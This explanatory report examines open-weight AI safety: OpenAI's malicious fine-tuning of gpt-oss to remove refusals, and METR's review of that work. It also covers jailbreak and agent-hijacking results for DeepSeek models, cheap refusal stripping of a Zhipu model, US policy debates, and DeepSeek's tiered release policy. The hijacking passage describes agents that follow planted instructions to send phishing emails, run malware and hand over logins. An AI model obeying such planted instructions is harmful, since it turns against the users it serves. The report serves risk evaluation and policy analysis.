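The released model scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A tester who counted only refusals would have given the released model a perfect safety score and missed what it could do. The fine-tuned model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

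Wallace and colleagues concluded that the altered model was less capable than o3 overall. It did worse on their internal tests, but the two models were about equal on the tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit.

Malicious fine-tuning helped much less with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals made no difference. Extra training raised scores slightly on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated network attacks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early.

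The researchers also checked whether filtering the training text had made gpt-oss less knowledgeable about biology. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. The filtering was meant to be a safeguard that would remain even after someone removed the model's refusals. Once the researchers had trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the filtering had no substantial effect on the scores.

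Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the danger from models people could already get. They wrote that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They had not run the rival open models on the hacking tests, so their evidence on hacking was that gpt-oss performed poorly and did worse than o3.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR reviewed an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from an altered o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent.

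OpenAI's o3 had beaten the human experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a model counted as High risk. METR asked OpenAI to check that test more carefully and to train the altered model on more problems like those in it. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overstated performance, reran the models and added training data in which the task was to find deliberate errors in laboratory procedures.

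OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, including five of the six urgent ones. METR considered the sixth only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High risk. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that the altered model scored below o3 on most of the internal tests, but not how close either model came to OpenAI's limit.

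The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether the company should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public account for OpenAI's approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper, but it says the process did not change its conclusions.

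### Marginal risk and newer open models

The open models that OpenAI used to judge marginal risk all came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The argument that gpt-oss would add little danger therefore depended partly on what Chinese developers had already released. Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks to get past those models' refusals but did not maliciously fine-tune them. They probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make the Chinese models, which would make the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was.

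The study measures what a model can do once its refusals are gone, so it does not show whether gpt-oss resists jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's models. If refusals are equally easy to remove from two open models, the more capable one is more dangerous, even if it was originally much harder to jailbreak.

OpenAI's reassuring result therefore does not apply to more capable open models. Concordia found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 did better than human baselines on some biology tests and might help users solve laboratory problems. It could also help them find and exploit software flaws, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Concordia's scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's because the tests were different. But Concordia also judged V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in all five risk areas, so people can already download more dangerous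 models.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical risk even if no single release added much, and they recommended looking at a model's absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace. According to Liu, the policy DeepSeek posted in December 2026 would have the company test models without their service-side guardrails before releasing the weights. This testing would measure the risk from an unmodified download, but measuring the risk from a retrained copy would take a test like OpenAI's.

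## What advocates, officials and DeepSeek say and do

Journalists, officials and companies blame different things for DeepSeek's weak safeguards. CBS News titled an October 2026 explainer *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, attributing the weakness to open weights in general. That explanation holds for the removal of safeguards but less well for jailbreaks, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b resisted them about as well as the company's closed GPT-5. American officials mostly blame China. DeepSeek accepts that publishing weights creates extra risk, and it now has a policy for deciding when to publish them.

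### The case for open weights

Some well-known supporters of open models have a stake in them. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, which hosts the models, and Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. DeepSeek has a stake too, because free weights bring it users and attention.

DeepSeek argues in its December policy that outsiders can inspect an open model, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an account by a Chinese technology journalist. For inspection to make a model safer, outsiders have to find a weakness, the developer has to fix it, and users have to move to the fixed version. Outsiders do find weaknesses, and CAISI and AISI both tested DeepSeek models without relying on the company's servers. But FAR.AI found its jailbreaks through the official API, and outsiders can test closed models that way too. Published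 weights help more with studying how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

The later steps are less reliable. DeepSeek had not fixed the old public jailbreak that FAR.AI used on V4 Pro, and a criminal who already has a useful older copy of the model has no reason to download a fixed version.

Supporters also argue from marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists, as OpenAI did when it published gpt-oss. But OpenAI's own researchers warned that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The argument also doesn't justify weak refusals on DeepSeek's hosted service, because DeepSeek could strengthen them without withholding any weights.

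A third argument is that restricting open weights in the United States would speed up the adoption of Chinese models. Many companies want cheap models that they can adapt and run themselves, and they will use Chinese ones if American developers don't publish good ones. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America, by betting on frontier models, could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. According to a congressional investigation reported in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models, and the best American open model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

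Politicians who distrust Chinese AI largely accept this argument. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). But American open models would not necessarily be safer. Anyone could remove their refusals too, and Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's jailbreak test. Competing with China may be a good reason to publish weights, but that reason concerns influence and supply rather than safety.

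### Lutnick and the House chairs on safeguards

Commenting on CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement NIST published that DeepSeek's weakness "isn’t just technical" and "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company. The jailbreak gap it found is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were worse than those of the American reference models, but weak evidence about Chinese AI or foreign AI in general. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models later resisted published jailbreaks better than GPT-5 did. CAISI was following President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to evaluate frontier models from China, a task that doesn't require separating the effect of nationality from the effect of open weights.

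CAISI also measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert a model from the task its user gave it. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. Hijacking harms the user, so a business that self-hosts DeepSeek has to worry about it even if none of its staff would attempt a jailbreak.

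Others combined these findings with political ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the evaluation would build support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. It also quotes Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, who called the situation "like Huawei on steroids" because Chinese models are easier to subvert, more likely to repeat Communist Party narratives, and spreading fast. Hijacking is a serious concern on government devices, but jailbreaks matter much less there because few civil servants will try to get weapons advice from a chatbot at work.

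Two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, made a longer case against Chinese models on 20 November 2026, in a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China. They write in the foreword that safeguards on the newest open model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) can be stripped for a few thousand dollars because its weights are public. Bot Mutiny reports that the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

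This is evidence for the release-format explanation, but only for the removal of safeguards. The original 95 per cent refusal rate suggests that Zhipu had trained its model to refuse, though it doesn't show how well the model resists jailbreaks. OpenAI removed the refusals from a copy of gpt-oss just as thoroughly, so the result does not depend on the developer being Chinese.

The chairs also cite break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case is a reason to worry about criminals using capable models, but it doesn't necessarily show that safeguards failed. Chinese open models often help with hacking tasks when the request gives no sign of a criminal purpose, so an attacker may not need a jailbreak.

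### Censorship, data and dependence

Nationality has a clearer effect on political content. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Chinese law and censorship give developers a reason to shape such answers, whereas no law requires them to help with malware. According to Bot Mutiny, the House investigators also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. If that finding is correct, political training could weaken security in a way that jailbreak tests would miss. Open weights help somewhat, since a user who can retrain a model's refusals can also try to retrain its political answers.

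Most concerns about data involve DeepSeek's own app. CSIS reports that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned the app on government devices because of how it manages data, and that NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use DeepSeek. A self-hosted copy doesn't have to send anything to DeepSeek. The House committees accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

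Customers who host the model themselves protect their data but lose a hosting company's filters against misuse. An American cloud company with its own filters could offer both protections, though customers would have to trust that company instead.

The House chairs are mainly concerned about dependence on Chinese models. The announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), says the committees also examined whether American businesses are having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairs compare this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through small and rural American carriers until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that AI models are harder to trace than equipment because companies can adapt and rename them. For example, Anysphere built the flagship model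 of its Cursor coding tool on a model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says China is using state policy and capital to kill competition. The House chairs make a similar argument, citing state investment funds and subsidised computing. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that "we must … encourage open source", but Webster notes that Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech. The chairs say Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions would not affect the files American companies have already downloaded.

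The companies' evidence on dependence is mixed. Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. That is a much smaller problem than replacing equipment on thousands of radio masts. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, and to build American open models. Either measure could make sense even if DeepSeek's models resisted jailbreaks as well as OpenAI's do.

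### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews explains that hosting a model and releasing its weights require separate approvals, so DeepSeek may offer a model online without publishing its weights. Before releasing a model's weights, the company must also test the model without the filters that run on its servers.

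DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers. An L1 model is below the strongest open-weight model. An L2 model matches or exceeds that model but remains below the frontier models available through controlled channels, and an L3 model reaches the frontier. The company assigns a tier separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), so a model with average scores overall can still face strict conditions in one area.

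DeepSeek can put an L1 model online and publish its weights once the model passes the applicable safety assessment. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must also carry out a "red-line analysis" of whether the remaining risk is unacceptable, apply mitigations, consider releasing the model in stages, and get approval from its ethics committee. For an L3 model, it may publish the weights only if the analysis finds a safety margin below the red line and DeepSeek documents it internally. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

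V4 Pro 0813 came out before the policy, but it would probably have been L1 in every area, because Concordia AI judged it less capable than the best open models in all of them. Suppose DeepSeek builds a successor that gets the following invented scores, where higher means more dangerous.

| Risk area | Successor | Strongest open model | Frontier model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 85 | L2 |
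| Chemical and biological | 50 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 48 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 75 | L1 |

The cyberattack score alone would trigger the red-line analysis and send the weights to the committee. If further training raised that score to 86, the successor would be L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek might then withhold the weights and offer the model only through the hosted service, where filters and account bans reduce the risk.

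Now suppose that the successor still scores 72, but a competitor publishes an open model that scores 75. The successor drops to L1 for cyberattacks and no longer needs the extra analysis, although it is as dangerous as before. This release rule applies the marginal-risk argument and has the same weakness. The baseline is already high. In their foreword, the House chairs write that Zhipu's newest model can build complete exploits at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. DeepSeek does plan, according to 程, to record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, but L1 models don't need a red-line analysis.

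The tiers also give little information about how easily a model can be jailbroken. Liu and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* both describe them as comparisons of capability. A model that is easy to jailbreak can therefore be L1 if it is less capable than its rivals. The separate safety assessment could still stop it, but DeepSeek uses expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits.

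Still, the policy concedes that DeepSeek's control weakens once it publishes a model, and that some models may be safe enough to host but too dangerous to release. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers mitigations that keep working after release. These are hard to find. OpenAI, for example, filtered gpt-oss's training text to little effect. 程 reports that DeepSeek also relies on licences and acceptable-use terms to cover the harms it has identified. But DeepSeek usually uses the MIT licence, which is very permissive, and a criminal would ignore a stricter one.

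DeepSeek's own people make the most important decisions. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The policy requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that release them, but the committee includes people from the model and product teams, who may want a release to go ahead. DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses for L3 models. Concordia AI, the consultancy DeepSeek paid to assess V4 Pro, also helped define the dangers the company now looks for, because DeepSeek's red-line categories draw on a framework Concordia wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

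The policy is too new to have a track record, and Liu questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders will first be able to see how DeepSeek applies the policy when it publishes the model card for its next release. The card has to list the risks assessed, summarise the results and give the reasons for publishing.
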